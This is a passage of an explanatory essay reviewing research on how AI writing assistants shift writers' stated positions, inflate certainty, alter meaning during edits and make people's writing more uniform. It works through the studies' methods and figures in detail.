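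Requarth describes a similar result from before chatbots. Researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices, and the prices swayed both groups' valuations equally. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, but the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

### Seeing the change and keeping it

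Not every writer misses the influence. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed noticed that their post had moved away from their original neutral stance, and said they were "fine with it" because they could have changed it back.

This person was watching a replay, though, so they may not have noticed the shift while writing. Choice blindness would also lead us to expect them to approve of the shift afterwards. But people are entitled to change their minds when they meet a good point, and an outsider can't easily distinguish that from choice blindness.

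Other writers notice the change and are less happy about it. In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy chatbot users reported losing their voice but handed in the essays anyway.

People seem to feel that a text is more their own when they had more control over it. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment from July 2022 in which 30 people produced postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. Each person wrote one card alone, edited up to 30 words of a GPT-3 card, chose one of three GPT-3 cards, and accepted one GPT-3 card unchanged. They mostly felt that the GPT-3 cards, including the one they could edit, belonged to the AI. For half of the participants, the researchers had trained the model on the person's own writing, but this had no detectable effect on whose text they felt it was. Those who felt more in control of a card were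 more likely to regard it as their own.

People using inline suggestions may miss the influence because they type much of the text themselves and approve the rest a few words at a time. This gives them a strong sense of control even when the assistant has chosen the subject.

The postcard writers knew they'd had help, but for each kind of AI-written card, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI when they uploaded the cards to a website and filled in the author's name. Seventeen thought labelling such text shouldn't be compulsory. Some saw the AI as just a tool, and one worried that people would be offended to learn that the sender hadn't bothered to write. The sample was small and little was at stake with a made-up postcard, but Draxler and colleagues found the same reluctance in a second study with 96 people.

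## Do ordinary assistants change a writer's position or meaning?

An ordinary assistant, meaning a commercial model used as supplied, has no hidden instruction to take a side in a dispute over Mill Lane, but it may still change Ruth's position. Researchers who compared AI-assisted texts from such models with texts that people wrote unaided found changes in both position and meaning. They disagree about the direction of those changes and about how much of a writer's meaning survives.

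### How the writer comes across

In the largest comparison, the main study by Röttger and colleagues, UK adults wrote paragraphs on political questions and could edit AI versions of them. The AI versions came from ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek models widely available in mid-2025. Readers rated both sets of paragraphs without knowing that AI might be involved. On a scale of 0 to 100, they judged the AI-assisted writers to be 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions and 7.8 points more confident. They also found the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative and their writers more optimistic and less angry.

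A 4.5-point shift is small for any one paragraph, but the three models moved nearly all the ratings in the same direction, and by almost the same amount on average. The changes therefore don't cancel out across many writers, and a writer can't avoid them by switching between these models.

The changes were generally smaller when the model had more to work with. They averaged 10.5 points when it had only the writer's numerical rating, and 4.8 when it had the full paragraph and was asked to "rewrite" it. Asking it to "improve" the paragraph moved the ratings slightly more, by 6.0 points. Giving it the writer's reasons as bullet points made surprisingly little difference, with an average change of 10.2, apparently because the bullet points didn't show how the writer would have argued them.

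People whose own paragraphs made them seem unusually unsure gained about 18 points of apparent confidence with the assistants, while people who already seemed very confident gained less than 3. Part of this gap is probably a statistical artefact, because only about ten readers rated each paragraph. A paragraph that scored low because it happened to get harsh readers would tend to score higher with new readers, even if nobody had changed a word.

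The writers could have corrected any of this, but they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and mostly lightly. Asked how acceptable various effects would be, they rated seeming clearer 80.8 out of 100 on average, but seeming more extreme only 35.0. Yet warning another group of writers about such effects did not lead them to edit more.

### Could the AI version be closer to what the writer thinks?

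In roughly a third of cases, writers preferred the AI version and said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. They could be right, since many people hold firm opinions but write about them hesitantly. An assistant that made such a paragraph firmer would bring it closer to what the writer thinks.

Röttger and colleagues found that AI help made readers' judgements of the writers less accurate. They compared those judgements with the writers' own earlier answers to some of the same questions, such as how confident the writers were. If the AI versions had corrected misleading paragraphs, readers' judgements should have moved closer to the writers' answers.

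This counts against the idea that the assistants were mostly correcting clumsy writing. They may still have done so for some people, since judgements can become less accurate on average while improving for, say, a third of the writers. But a writer's approval isn't strong evidence that this happened. The choice blindness experiments showed that people will defend a statement that someone has secretly reversed. A writer may also say that the AI paragraph reflects their opinion better because it contains a good argument they hadn't thought of. They may sincerely agree with the argument, but a reader would be wrong to take it as their reason for holding the view.

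### Do readers act on the difference?

Two follow-up experiments tested whether these impressions affect what readers do. In one, 802 people read four paragraphs each. For each paragraph, they received 20p and could give any part of it to the writer, knowing the gift would triple and the writer could return some of it. They gave AI-assisted writers 1.56p more than unaided ones, which suggests greater trust. In the other, 7,996 people rated their agreement with a political proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than unaided ones.

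Both effects were larger where the assistant had changed readers' impressions most. In those cases, AI-assisted writers received 2.49p more than unaided writers and moved readers 2.87 points further. Where the assistant had changed impressions little, they received only 0.58p more and were no more persuasive.

Röttger and colleagues take this as evidence that distortion, rather than AI help as such, produces the extra trust and persuasion. But their measure of distortion is an average that includes how clear and informative a paragraph seems. The most "distorted" paragraphs therefore probably include many poor ones that the assistant turned into good ones, which readers would find more convincing. They also selected paragraphs by how much the assistant had changed them, rather than varying the amount of change at random. So the experiments can't separate the effect of a firmer stance from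 that of better prose.

### More extreme or more neutral?

An experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, seems to contradict all this. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on the chatbot than among people without one. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified the essays as for, against or neutral.

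The heavy users chose to rely on the chatbot, so this is not a randomised comparison. If the light users took sides as often as the people without a chatbot, the increase across everyone given access to it would be only about 34%. With groups this small, chance could easily produce a difference that size.

The transcripts show how a chatbot can soften an essay. One light user asked how to make a draft clearer. The user had written that "you can clearly see that money is not a necessity for happiness", although later in the draft they raised doubts. The chatbot suggested saying that true happiness "often stems from relationships and experiences". In the finished essay, the user wrote that money was "not strictly necessary" and that the answer might depend entirely on the individual. Another participant asked how money leads to happiness, a question that assumes it does, and the chatbot began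 by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted".

The two results are probably compatible, because the models had different information about what the writer thought. In the UK study, the model always received the writer's position in some form. It then wrote in support of that position, often making more points than the writer had. A chatbot asked to write about money and happiness may not receive a position to support, in which case it writes a balanced answer.

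Abdulhai and colleagues' examples of AI edits to the 2021 student essays on self-driving cars fit this explanation. One student listed four arguments for the cars and four against, then came down in favour. Asked for a general revision, GPT-5 mini made the essay more one-sided by reducing the case against to a remark that the technology is imperfect and calling its deployment "the responsible course". Another student's opening paragraph described Google's work on the cars without yet taking a side. When Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded it, the model made the essay more neutral by ending the new version with the claim that the cars present "a complex dual potential".

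The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the matter. One asked about political propositions, and the other asked a question to which "it depends" is a sensible answer. One used readers' ratings, and the other had a model sort the responses into three categories. But if the explanation is right, Ruth would get a balanced letter if she asked for "something about traffic on Mill Lane". If she gave the assistant a draft demanding that the council close the lane this year, it would be more likely to make the demand firmer than to soften it to "consider closing".

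### When the request is only to edit

Editing should be the safest use of an assistant, because a finished draft leaves much less to fill in. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this by having three models revise the 86 student essays. In their most striking example, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to revise an essay for grammar.

The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". In the edited version, "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", and America is not ready for the cars until it can implement them efficiently. In symbols, where B stands for the benefits and D for the drawbacks, the two comparisons are:

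- Student: B is not greater than D, so B ≤ D.
- Edited version: D is not greater than B, so D ≤ B.

Both comparisons can be true only if the benefits and drawbacks are exactly equal. The student's comparison supports the conclusion that America isn't ready. The edited one supports the opposite conclusion, but the sentence still says America isn't ready, so the argument no longer makes sense. The model also made the conclusion firmer by removing "perhaps", and added a condition under which the conclusion would no longer apply. None of these changes corrects a grammatical error.

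One example can't show how often this happens. Besides the request for a grammar check, the models received an expert's comments on the draft's claims and evidence, and may have been acting on them. Without those comments, the average shift in an essay's embedding (the list of numbers that represents a text's meaning) after grammar edits fell from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini and from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. A plain grammar check therefore seems considerably safer than the example suggests.

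To measure how much of the students' vocabulary the models replaced, the researchers used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This treats each text as a set of word frequencies. If P(w) is the share of the draft's words that are the word w, Q(w) is its share in the revision, and M(w) is the average of the two, then:

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w) ÷ M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w) ÷ M(w)]

The sums run over all the words, and a word with a frequency of zero adds nothing. The result is 0 if the two texts use the same words equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. Suppose a draft reads "close lane" and its revision reads "shut lane". "Lane" has a frequency of ½ in both texts, so it adds nothing. "Close" has a frequency of ½ in the draft and an average of ¼ across the two texts, so the first sum is ½ × log₂(2) = ½. The second sum is also ½, because of "shut", and the divergence is ¼ + ¼ = ½.

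The models replaced much more of the vocabulary than the students did. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476 and many of GPT-5 mini's scored above 0.7. These scores aren't percentages of words replaced, partly because some software reports the square root of the formula's result.

The researchers describe one prompt as asking for "minimal" edits, but it told the model to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length. That wording explains why the three models averaged between 0.57 and 0.62 with this prompt, higher than Claude's score for a general revision. The result shows how much models change an essay when someone asks for a rewrite, but provides little evidence of what they do when someone asks for light edits.

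Jensen-Shannon divergence also does not measure meaning. Replacing "close the lane" with "shut the lane" raises the score, even though the demand is the same. Adding "not" to a 500-word letter would reverse the demand but leave the score close to zero.

Other comparisons measure something a little closer to meaning. In general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and tended to replace arguments from personal experience with logical or statistical ones. *Voice Under Revision* reports a similar shift in personal narratives. The rewritten stories had fewer words that link causes to effects and more abstract language, so narrators seemed more distant from their own experiences. Asking the model to preserve the author's voice made these changes smaller, but most still went in the same direction.

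### What a similarity score can hide

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish texts from before ChatGPT's release, such as Reddit stories and research abstracts. The semantic similarity between the original and the rewrite was above 0.95 for 87% of the texts, and they concluded that the models had preserved the core meaning while making the style more uniform.

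Their sample rewrites give this limited support. In one story, the narrator struggles against leather straps that bind them to a chair. Every version keeps the restraints, the squeaking and the narrator's limited ability to twist, even one in academic prose ("limited torsional mobility of the torso remained"). The versions clearly describe the same event, but a short scene like this has no conclusion that a rewrite could reverse.

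A score above 0.95 can't show that the conclusion of an argument survived. Imagine an embedding with three numbers, for topic, position and style. Real embeddings don't separate these so neatly, but the arithmetic works the same way. Let the original text be (10, 1, 0). If a rewrite reverses the position and changes nothing else, it becomes (10, −1, 0), and the cosine similarity is:

(100 − 1) ÷ (√101 × √101) = 99 ÷ 101 ≈ 0.98

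If another rewrite keeps the position but changes the style, it might be (10, 1, 4). Its similarity to the original is:

(100 + 1 + 0) ÷ (√101 × √117) ≈ 0.93

The rewrite that reverses the writer's position gets the higher score because both texts are mostly about the same topic, and the position accounts for only a small part of the numbers.

Real embedding models can also rate a sentence as closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that people had rated nearly identical in meaning. Nine models gave the paraphrase similarity scores between 0.82 and 0.95 and the negation scores between 0.93 and 0.97. Eight models scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and one scored them equally.

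Cao also found that one family of models gave scores of 0.6 or above even to sentence pairs that people had judged almost completely dissimilar. Cao didn't test the model that Sourati and colleagues used, but the result shows that a score of 0.95 means little unless we know how unrelated texts score on the same model.

Longer texts can make the problem worse, because a single "not" is a smaller part of them. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about grants for former Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" produced a similarity score of 0.96 with the original, while a negated version scored higher, at 0.98.

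Abdulhai and colleagues' argument that the models changed what the students meant has the same weakness, because it relies partly on embeddings. Embeddings can miss a new conclusion, but they can also shift when only the style changes, so a shift doesn't establish a change of meaning. Their example of the reversed comparison is better evidence, because anyone can see the difference by reading the two sentences.

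The two findings can both be right, because a model can keep nearly all of a text's content and still change its most important clause. Researchers have to compare texts claim by claim to find out how often this happens.

### Lost hedges and broader claims

Some of the clearest evidence of this kind concerns hedges, words or phrases such as "may", "suggests" or "in some patients" that limit a claim's strength or scope. Similarity scores are a poor way to look for them because embedding models handle both hedges and negation poorly, according to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025).

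Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries that ten models produced from research abstracts and articles. They counted three kinds of change as broadening a finding: dropping a quantity, so that a result about some patients becomes one about patients in general; changing the past tense to the present, so that what happened in one sample reads as what generally happens; and turning a finding into a recommendation.

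For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the summaries experts had written of the same articles for a medical journal's digest. Broad conclusions were 45 to 60 percentage points more common in ChatGPT-4o's summaries than in the original abstracts. For Claude models, the gap was at most 20 points, and sometimes there was none. An instruction to avoid inaccuracies didn't help, and on medical abstracts it raised ChatGPT-4o's gap from 45 points to 60.

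These rates probably overstate the harm, because summaries often use the present tense and readers may not take it as a broader claim. Summaries also have to leave something out. A model has less need to do that when it rewrites a single sentence, which is closer to what a writing assistant does.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models change the certainty of claims when they paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. When asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, the five models changed its degree of certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases. When asked for a version suitable for the *New York Times*, they changed it in up to 75%. Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one radiology example, the original named a lung disease as a possible explanation for what the scan showed, and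 the paraphrase stated it as the cause.

By the same measure, journalists changed the certainty of the scientific findings in 23.9% of their news versions, about half the rate of the best model. The comparison is rough, since the journalists had other information and other aims.

Another AI model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which text in each pair sounded more certain. When 129 people judged a sample of the pairs, they often disagreed, and the model matched their average opinion better than the typical person did. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the assistants' general tendency to make text sound more certain is harder to dismiss. It also fits the finding that readers thought AI-assisted writers were more confident.

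When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences repeatedly, the share with inflated certainty rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. Larger models helped only sometimes. On the newspaper task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Haiku, but the full GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version.

Models newer than those in the earlier tests still seem to overstate their sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) used an AI scoring system to compare the conclusions of AI-written research reports with the sources they cited. The system rated about a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions as materially stronger or broader than the evidence, compared with about half of Claude Opus 5.5's and 85–93% of Gemini Deep Research's. Writing a report from many sources is harder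 than editing someone's draft, so these rates don't apply to tasks like polishing a letter.

A second assistant asked to check the first one's edits can miss changes in meaning. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one change in meaning in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "roughly" with "exactly" or "some" with "all". Four models then judged whether the meaning had been preserved. They wrongly approved the changed sentence 23 to 60 percentage points more often when the prose around it had also changed. In one case, a model labeled the change from "often" to "always" as minor and approved the passage. Giving the models a short checklist that mentioned certainty and frequency prevented most of these mistakes.

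### Judgements in peer review

In most of these experiments, little depended on the exact wording of the text. Abdulhai and colleagues looked for similar effects in peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers have a reason to be careful because senior colleagues can see who wrote each review. The researchers used about 9,000 papers that each had one review that Pangram, a commercial AI detector, classed as entirely human-written and one that it classed as AI-generated.

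In their paper's abstract, the average score from AI-written reviews is a full point higher than from human ones. In the results section, the averages are 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of only 0.3. On the conference's scale from 0 to 10, a 4 means "borderline reject" and a 6 means "borderline accept", so both averages are close to "borderline reject". The smaller difference is more reliable because the paper includes the averages behind it.

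The reviews also gave different reasons. About 17% of human reviews praised a paper's clarity and 14% criticised the lack of it, compared with 12% and 6% of AI-written ones. Clarity may have come up less in AI-written reviews because a language model can extract the content of a badly organised paper without getting frustrated. AI-written reviews focused more on reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work) and scalability (whether a method would work on larger problems). Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. About 4% of AI-written reviews praised reproducibility, compared with about 2% of human ones, although the relative increase was 136%.

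Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so differences in paper quality can't explain the results, but differences between the reviewers might. Someone who hands the writing to an assistant may have less time, know the subject less well or be more lenient to begin with. They may also have settled on a score before asking the assistant for reasons to support it. To find out whether using an assistant changes a reviewer's judgement, researchers would have to decide at random which reviewers could use one.

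## Does shared assistance make people's writing more alike?

An assistant that changes Ruth's letter about Mill Lane may change her neighbours' letters in much the same way. Each letter could get better while the council ends up reading several versions of the same letter. Neither Ruth nor anyone else who reads only her letter could notice this homogenization, because it shows only when the letters are compared.

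### Measuring how alike texts are

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, score each essay by its average similarity to every other essay on the same topic:

hom(d | t) = [1 ÷ (|Dₜ| − 1)] × Σ sim(d, d′)

Here d is an essay on topic t, |Dₜ| is the number of essays on that topic, and the sum runs over every other essay d′ on the topic. A collection's score is the average of its essays' scores, and a higher score means the essays are more alike.

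The formula works with any measure of similarity. One that Padmakumar and He used, Rouge-L, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with or without other words in between. For two texts of equal length, the score is the number of shared words divided by that length. Suppose three residents each write five words about Mill Lane:

| Writer | Alone | With the assistant |
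|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Children cannot cross the lane | Closing the lane protects children |
| Sam | Lorries shake the old houses | Closing the lane protects houses |
| Priya | Cyclists avoid the lane now | Closing the lane protects cyclists |

Without the assistant, Ruth and Priya share two words out of five ("the" and "lane"), which gives a similarity of 0.4. Sam shares only "the" with each of them, which gives 0.2. Each writer's score is the average of their similarities to the other two, so Ruth and Priya each score (0.4 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.3, and Sam scores (0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.2. The average for the collection is about 0.27. With the assistant, every pair shares four words out of five, and the average rises to 0.8.

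Someone rating these texts one at a time might well prefer the new versions, because each now states what the council should do. But a councillor who reads all three no longer learns that lorries shake the houses or that cyclists have stopped using the lane. Homogenization is a property of the whole collection, so it can increase even as each text gets better.

Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, found this convergence in real essays. They had GPT-5 mini improve 1,375 student essays and used GPT-5 to score how well the parts of each essay connected, from 1 to 5. The average score rose from 2.09 to 4.07 for the weakest third and from 3.49 to 4.12 for the strongest third, shrinking the gap between them from 1.40 points to 0.05. The essays probably converged less than these scores suggest, because GPT-5 gave nearly every improved essay about a 4,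 which hides the remaining differences.

### An early experiment with two kinds of model

Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers, who produced 300 essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. They wrote 100 essays alone, 100 with GPT-3 and 100 with InstructGPT. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next word, while InstructGPT, a later OpenAI model, also had preference tuning. When using a model, writers pressed tab to see five possible continuations. They had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject all of them.

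To compare the essays' ideas, the researchers had another model reduce each essay to about seven key points and then compared the lists. The average Rouge-L similarity was 0.1536 for unaided essays, 0.1578 with GPT-3 and 0.1660 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than the unaided ones, by about 8%. About 2.3% of the five-word sequences in the InstructGPT essays were repeats, compared with 0.9% in the unaided essays.

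The extra similarity came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed. The sentences people wrote themselves were no more alike than usual. Heavier use can't explain the difference between the models, because writers accepted about 70% of each model's suggestions, and each model supplied roughly a third of the text.

This seems to conflict with Bhat and colleagues' finding that people tended to raise a slanted assistant's topics in their own words. But Padmakumar and He's writers asked for suggestions when they wanted them, whereas the slanted assistant interrupted people who had paused to think and kept returning to one side of the argument.

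The test probably overstated the statistical significance of the results, because it treated the essays' scores as independent even though the similarity between two essays counts towards both of their scores. Both models are also long out of date, so the experiment is now most useful for the contrast between them.

### Why a model's output might be narrow

A model that has only learned to predict text should roughly reproduce the variety in its training data. If people open letters of complaint in several ways, the model gives each opening some probability. Preference tuning then moves probability towards the answers that raters like.

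Suppose a model starts such letters in one of three ways, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The chance that two people get the same opening is the sum of the squares:

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34

If raters prefer the first opening and tuning multiplies its weight by 3.5, the weights become 1.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Dividing by their total, 2, gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. The chance of a match is now:

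0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² ≈ 0.54

None of the raters asked for uniformity. They each judged one letter at a time and happened to share a preference.

Sourati and colleagues argue that both stages of training narrow a model's output, the first because it favours the most likely continuation and the second, preference tuning, because it follows the tastes of a limited group of raters. Their first point is less convincing, since a model that learns how likely each continuation is doesn't always have to use the most likely one, although software can be set to favour likely words. Padmakumar and He set both GPT-3 and InstructGPT to high randomness, and GPT-3 had no significant effect. But InstructGPT had other training that GPT-3 lacked, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

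Studies of newer models don't isolate it either, but they show that the narrowing hasn't gone away. For *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had 247 people write two short essays, either alone or with AI comments of up to 50 words each. People who had one assistant, either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, wrote better essays than people writing alone, but their key points were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.748 compared with 0.735. These scores use embeddings, so they aren't comparable with the Rouge-L scores above. The difference is small, but it arose even though the assistant only commented on the essays.

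Using a different company's chatbot may not make people's writing much more varied. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Wenger and Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. Individually, the chatbots mostly did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but their answers were much more alike than the people's. When the researchers increased the randomness to add variety, the chatbots began to produce nonsense.

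### Stories, research abstracts and local news

Sourati and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026) looked for homogenization in published writing. They scored each text's complexity using five features, such as how varied its vocabulary is and how far apart grammatically linked words are. They then calculated the variance of these scores for each month to measure how widely the texts differed in complexity. This is a narrower measure than average similarity, because two texts can be equally complex and have nothing else in common.

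The researchers compared the trends before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They also ran a Granger test to check whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months helps predict the variance, beyond what the variance's own history can predict. They used an AI detector to estimate that share.

| Source | Texts | Variance before ChatGPT | Variance afterwards | Did AI use help predict it? |
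|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories on Reddit | 318,490 | No clear trend | Falling | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Computer science abstracts on arXiv, a site for research papers | 80,238 | Already falling | Falling almost three times as fast | Yes (p = 0.036) |
| Local news on Patch, a US site | 379,583 | Rising slightly | Sudden drop, then falling | No (p = 0.114) |

ChatGPT can't have caused the decline in the abstracts before 2022, and whatever caused it may have continued after that. The sudden drop in local news is also hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because it coincides with ChatGPT's release, when hardly any reporters could have been using it. A change in how Patch worked seems at least as likely a cause.

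The negative result for local news doesn't rule out an effect. The test had little chance of detecting one, because it used 20 months of history for each prediction and the Patch data stop in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. The Reddit test also used 20 months of history, with only two years of data after the release, so its positive result needs caution too. A Granger test shows whether one series helps to predict another, not whether it causes it.

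The researchers also measured complexity in the AI-polished texts whose meaning they had compared with the originals. They report that polishing 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts reduced the variance in complexity by 21–50%, though not in every case. For the instructions to rephrase the text and to correct its grammar, the paper lists 12 combinations of model, source and instruction. Variance fell significantly in ten of these, fell by an amount small enough to be chance in another, and rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the abstracts' grammar.

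In a further experiment, the researchers trained classifiers to predict traits such as age, political party and personality from people's original writing, then tested them on AI-rewritten versions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for party fell from 0.66 to 0.59, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. The score for age group fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 for random guessing.

Some of these cues may have changed rather than disappeared. The classifiers had learned only from original texts, and one trained on rewritten texts might have found new cues, so the researchers also checked known links between words and traits in the rewritten texts. Women in the US Congress used more negative emotional words than men in the originals (d = 0.25), and rewriting removed most of that difference (d = 0.09). Other losses are doubtful because the researchers counted a link as gone once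 it was no longer statistically significant. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use, for example, fell only from 0.064 to 0.055. The link between neuroticism and negative emotional words was unchanged.

The three models, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro, came out between 2022 and 2024, so the exact percentages may not hold for the assistants people use now.

### Whose style becomes the common one?

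Texts can all move in the same direction without becoming more alike. If an assistant made every writer sound ten points more confident, the differences between them would stay the same. So the AI edits that Abdulhai and colleagues studied do not show homogenization just because they shared a direction. Röttger and colleagues' results come closer to showing it, because the writers who had sounded least sure had the largest increase in how confident they sounded, which narrowed the range of impressions readers got.

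Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, offer a mathematical account that helps to separate the two effects. They describe a style as a list of how often a writer uses various words and constructions. Let rᵢ be the style that writer i prefers, q the assistant's style, and λ the strength of the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1. With repeated use, the writer's style settles at:

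aᵢ = (1 − λ)rᵢ + λq

If λ is the same for everyone, subtracting writer j's style from writer i's gives:

aᵢ − aⱼ = (1 − λ)(rᵢ − rⱼ)

When all writers move 30% of the way towards an assistant's style, the differences between their writing shrink by 30%, whatever that style is. The style only determines the direction in which their writing shifts.

The same framework casts some doubt on a common prediction, which Sourati and colleagues repeat, that writing will keep getting more uniform as developers train new models on AI-influenced text. Thejaswi and colleagues show that if everyone conforms equally, such retraining changes the shared style but doesn't shrink the differences between writers any further. This result depends on their assumption that people's own preferences never change. If writers come to prefer what they read most often, the differences could keep shrinking.

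The paper also explains why people might accept more uniform writing even if they value variety. Conforming can make a writer clearer and more acceptable to reviewers, while other people bear part of the loss of that writer's distinctive style. Each writer may therefore conform more than is best for the group. The paper tests these ideas only in simulations.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, provide evidence about which style people's writing converges on. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to email their boss asking for two weeks' leave. Randomly chosen participants from each country received inline suggestions from GPT-4o.

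The suggestions made the Indian participants write more like the Americans. They changed not only which foods or celebrities the Indian participants mentioned, but also how they described their own food and festivals, which they now presented as a Western outsider might. The Americans also saved more effort than the Indian participants, perhaps because the suggestions were closer to what they already wanted to write.

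The samples were small, with only 24 Indians writing unaided. Nearly all the Indian participants spoke English, and they had signed up to an English-language research site, so people with less exposure to Western writing might have changed more or rejected more suggestions. Inline tools also give writers few ways to resist their influence. A chatbot user can explain that a description of Diwali is for relatives who celebrate it, but autocomplete usually has no place for such an instruction.

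Sourati and colleagues found that AI rewriting shifted texts in other common directions. After rewriting, their classifiers more often classified writers as older, male and less empathetic, and misclassified more Republican members of Congress as Democrats. These are classifier predictions based on speeches and essays, and human readers might not draw the same conclusions.

### How large is the effect?

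In 2024, Doshi and Hauser reported that people who could get ideas from GPT-4 wrote more creative stories, but their stories were more alike. In a meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity*, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled the results of that experiment, which had 293 participants, with those of three other studies. On average, AI reduced diversity by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect. Across 12 studies, including three of these four, people working with AI were more creative by 0.27 standard deviations.

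A later meta-analysis, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), found a much smaller effect. It pooled 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with AI and people working alone. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average increase in similarity of 0.334 standard deviations.

Holzner and colleagues had little evidence, which explains part of the gap. Their figure is an average of six comparisons with very different results, and it drops to 0.66 without one outlier. With all six included, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33, so the true average could be less than half the reported figure.

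One of the four studies may not belong in the comparison. It had 59 participants and 60 language models, and it seems to have compared stories by people with stories by models, rather than stories people wrote with and without help. Text that a model writes alone can be far more uniform than text a person writes with its help. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that AI-generated ideas were less diverse than human ones in all five datasets it examined, with d ranging from 0.38 to 5.54.

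The tasks also differed, and two of the four studies asked for business or research ideas. De Rooij and Biskjaer found the strongest homogenization when people solved a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker homogenization when they did open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A defined problem has fewer good answers, so people may rely more on what the assistant proposes.

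The choice of standard deviation can also change d a great deal. Suppose AI help raises the average similarity between texts by 0.02. If scores for individual pairs of texts have a standard deviation of 0.1, d is 0.2. If researchers first average each text's similarity to all the others, those averages vary much less. If their standard deviation is 0.02, the same increase gives a d of 1.

For these reasons, the smaller estimate is probably the better guide, though only a rough one for letters and essays, because it also covers ideas, stories, designs and visual art. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small effect outside the laboratory, for instance in comparisons of essays published before and after AI tools became common. They found signs that people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using AI. Dolan notes that both findings come from small groups of studies.

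### Results that point the other way

Even if experiments reliably show that AI assistance makes writing more alike, the effect may be hard to see in published writing until most people use these tools. If a fraction p of writers use an assistant, the chance that two randomly chosen texts both had AI help is p². This is only 4% at 20% use, and 36% at 60% use. If only those pairs become more alike, the average similarity across all texts will hardly rise at first.

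Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed all 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They concluded that the prose had not become more alike. Vocabulary within papers had become more varied, with one standard measure rising by 18.9% between 2021–23 and 2024–26. Sentence lengths varied as much as before.

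Those two measures track variety within a paper, but homogenization is a loss of differences between papers. Papers could become more alike even as their vocabulary grew richer, if every author adopted the same new words. Sourati and colleagues' results suggest something similar, since the average complexity of the texts they studied rose after ChatGPT's release while the differences between texts shrank.

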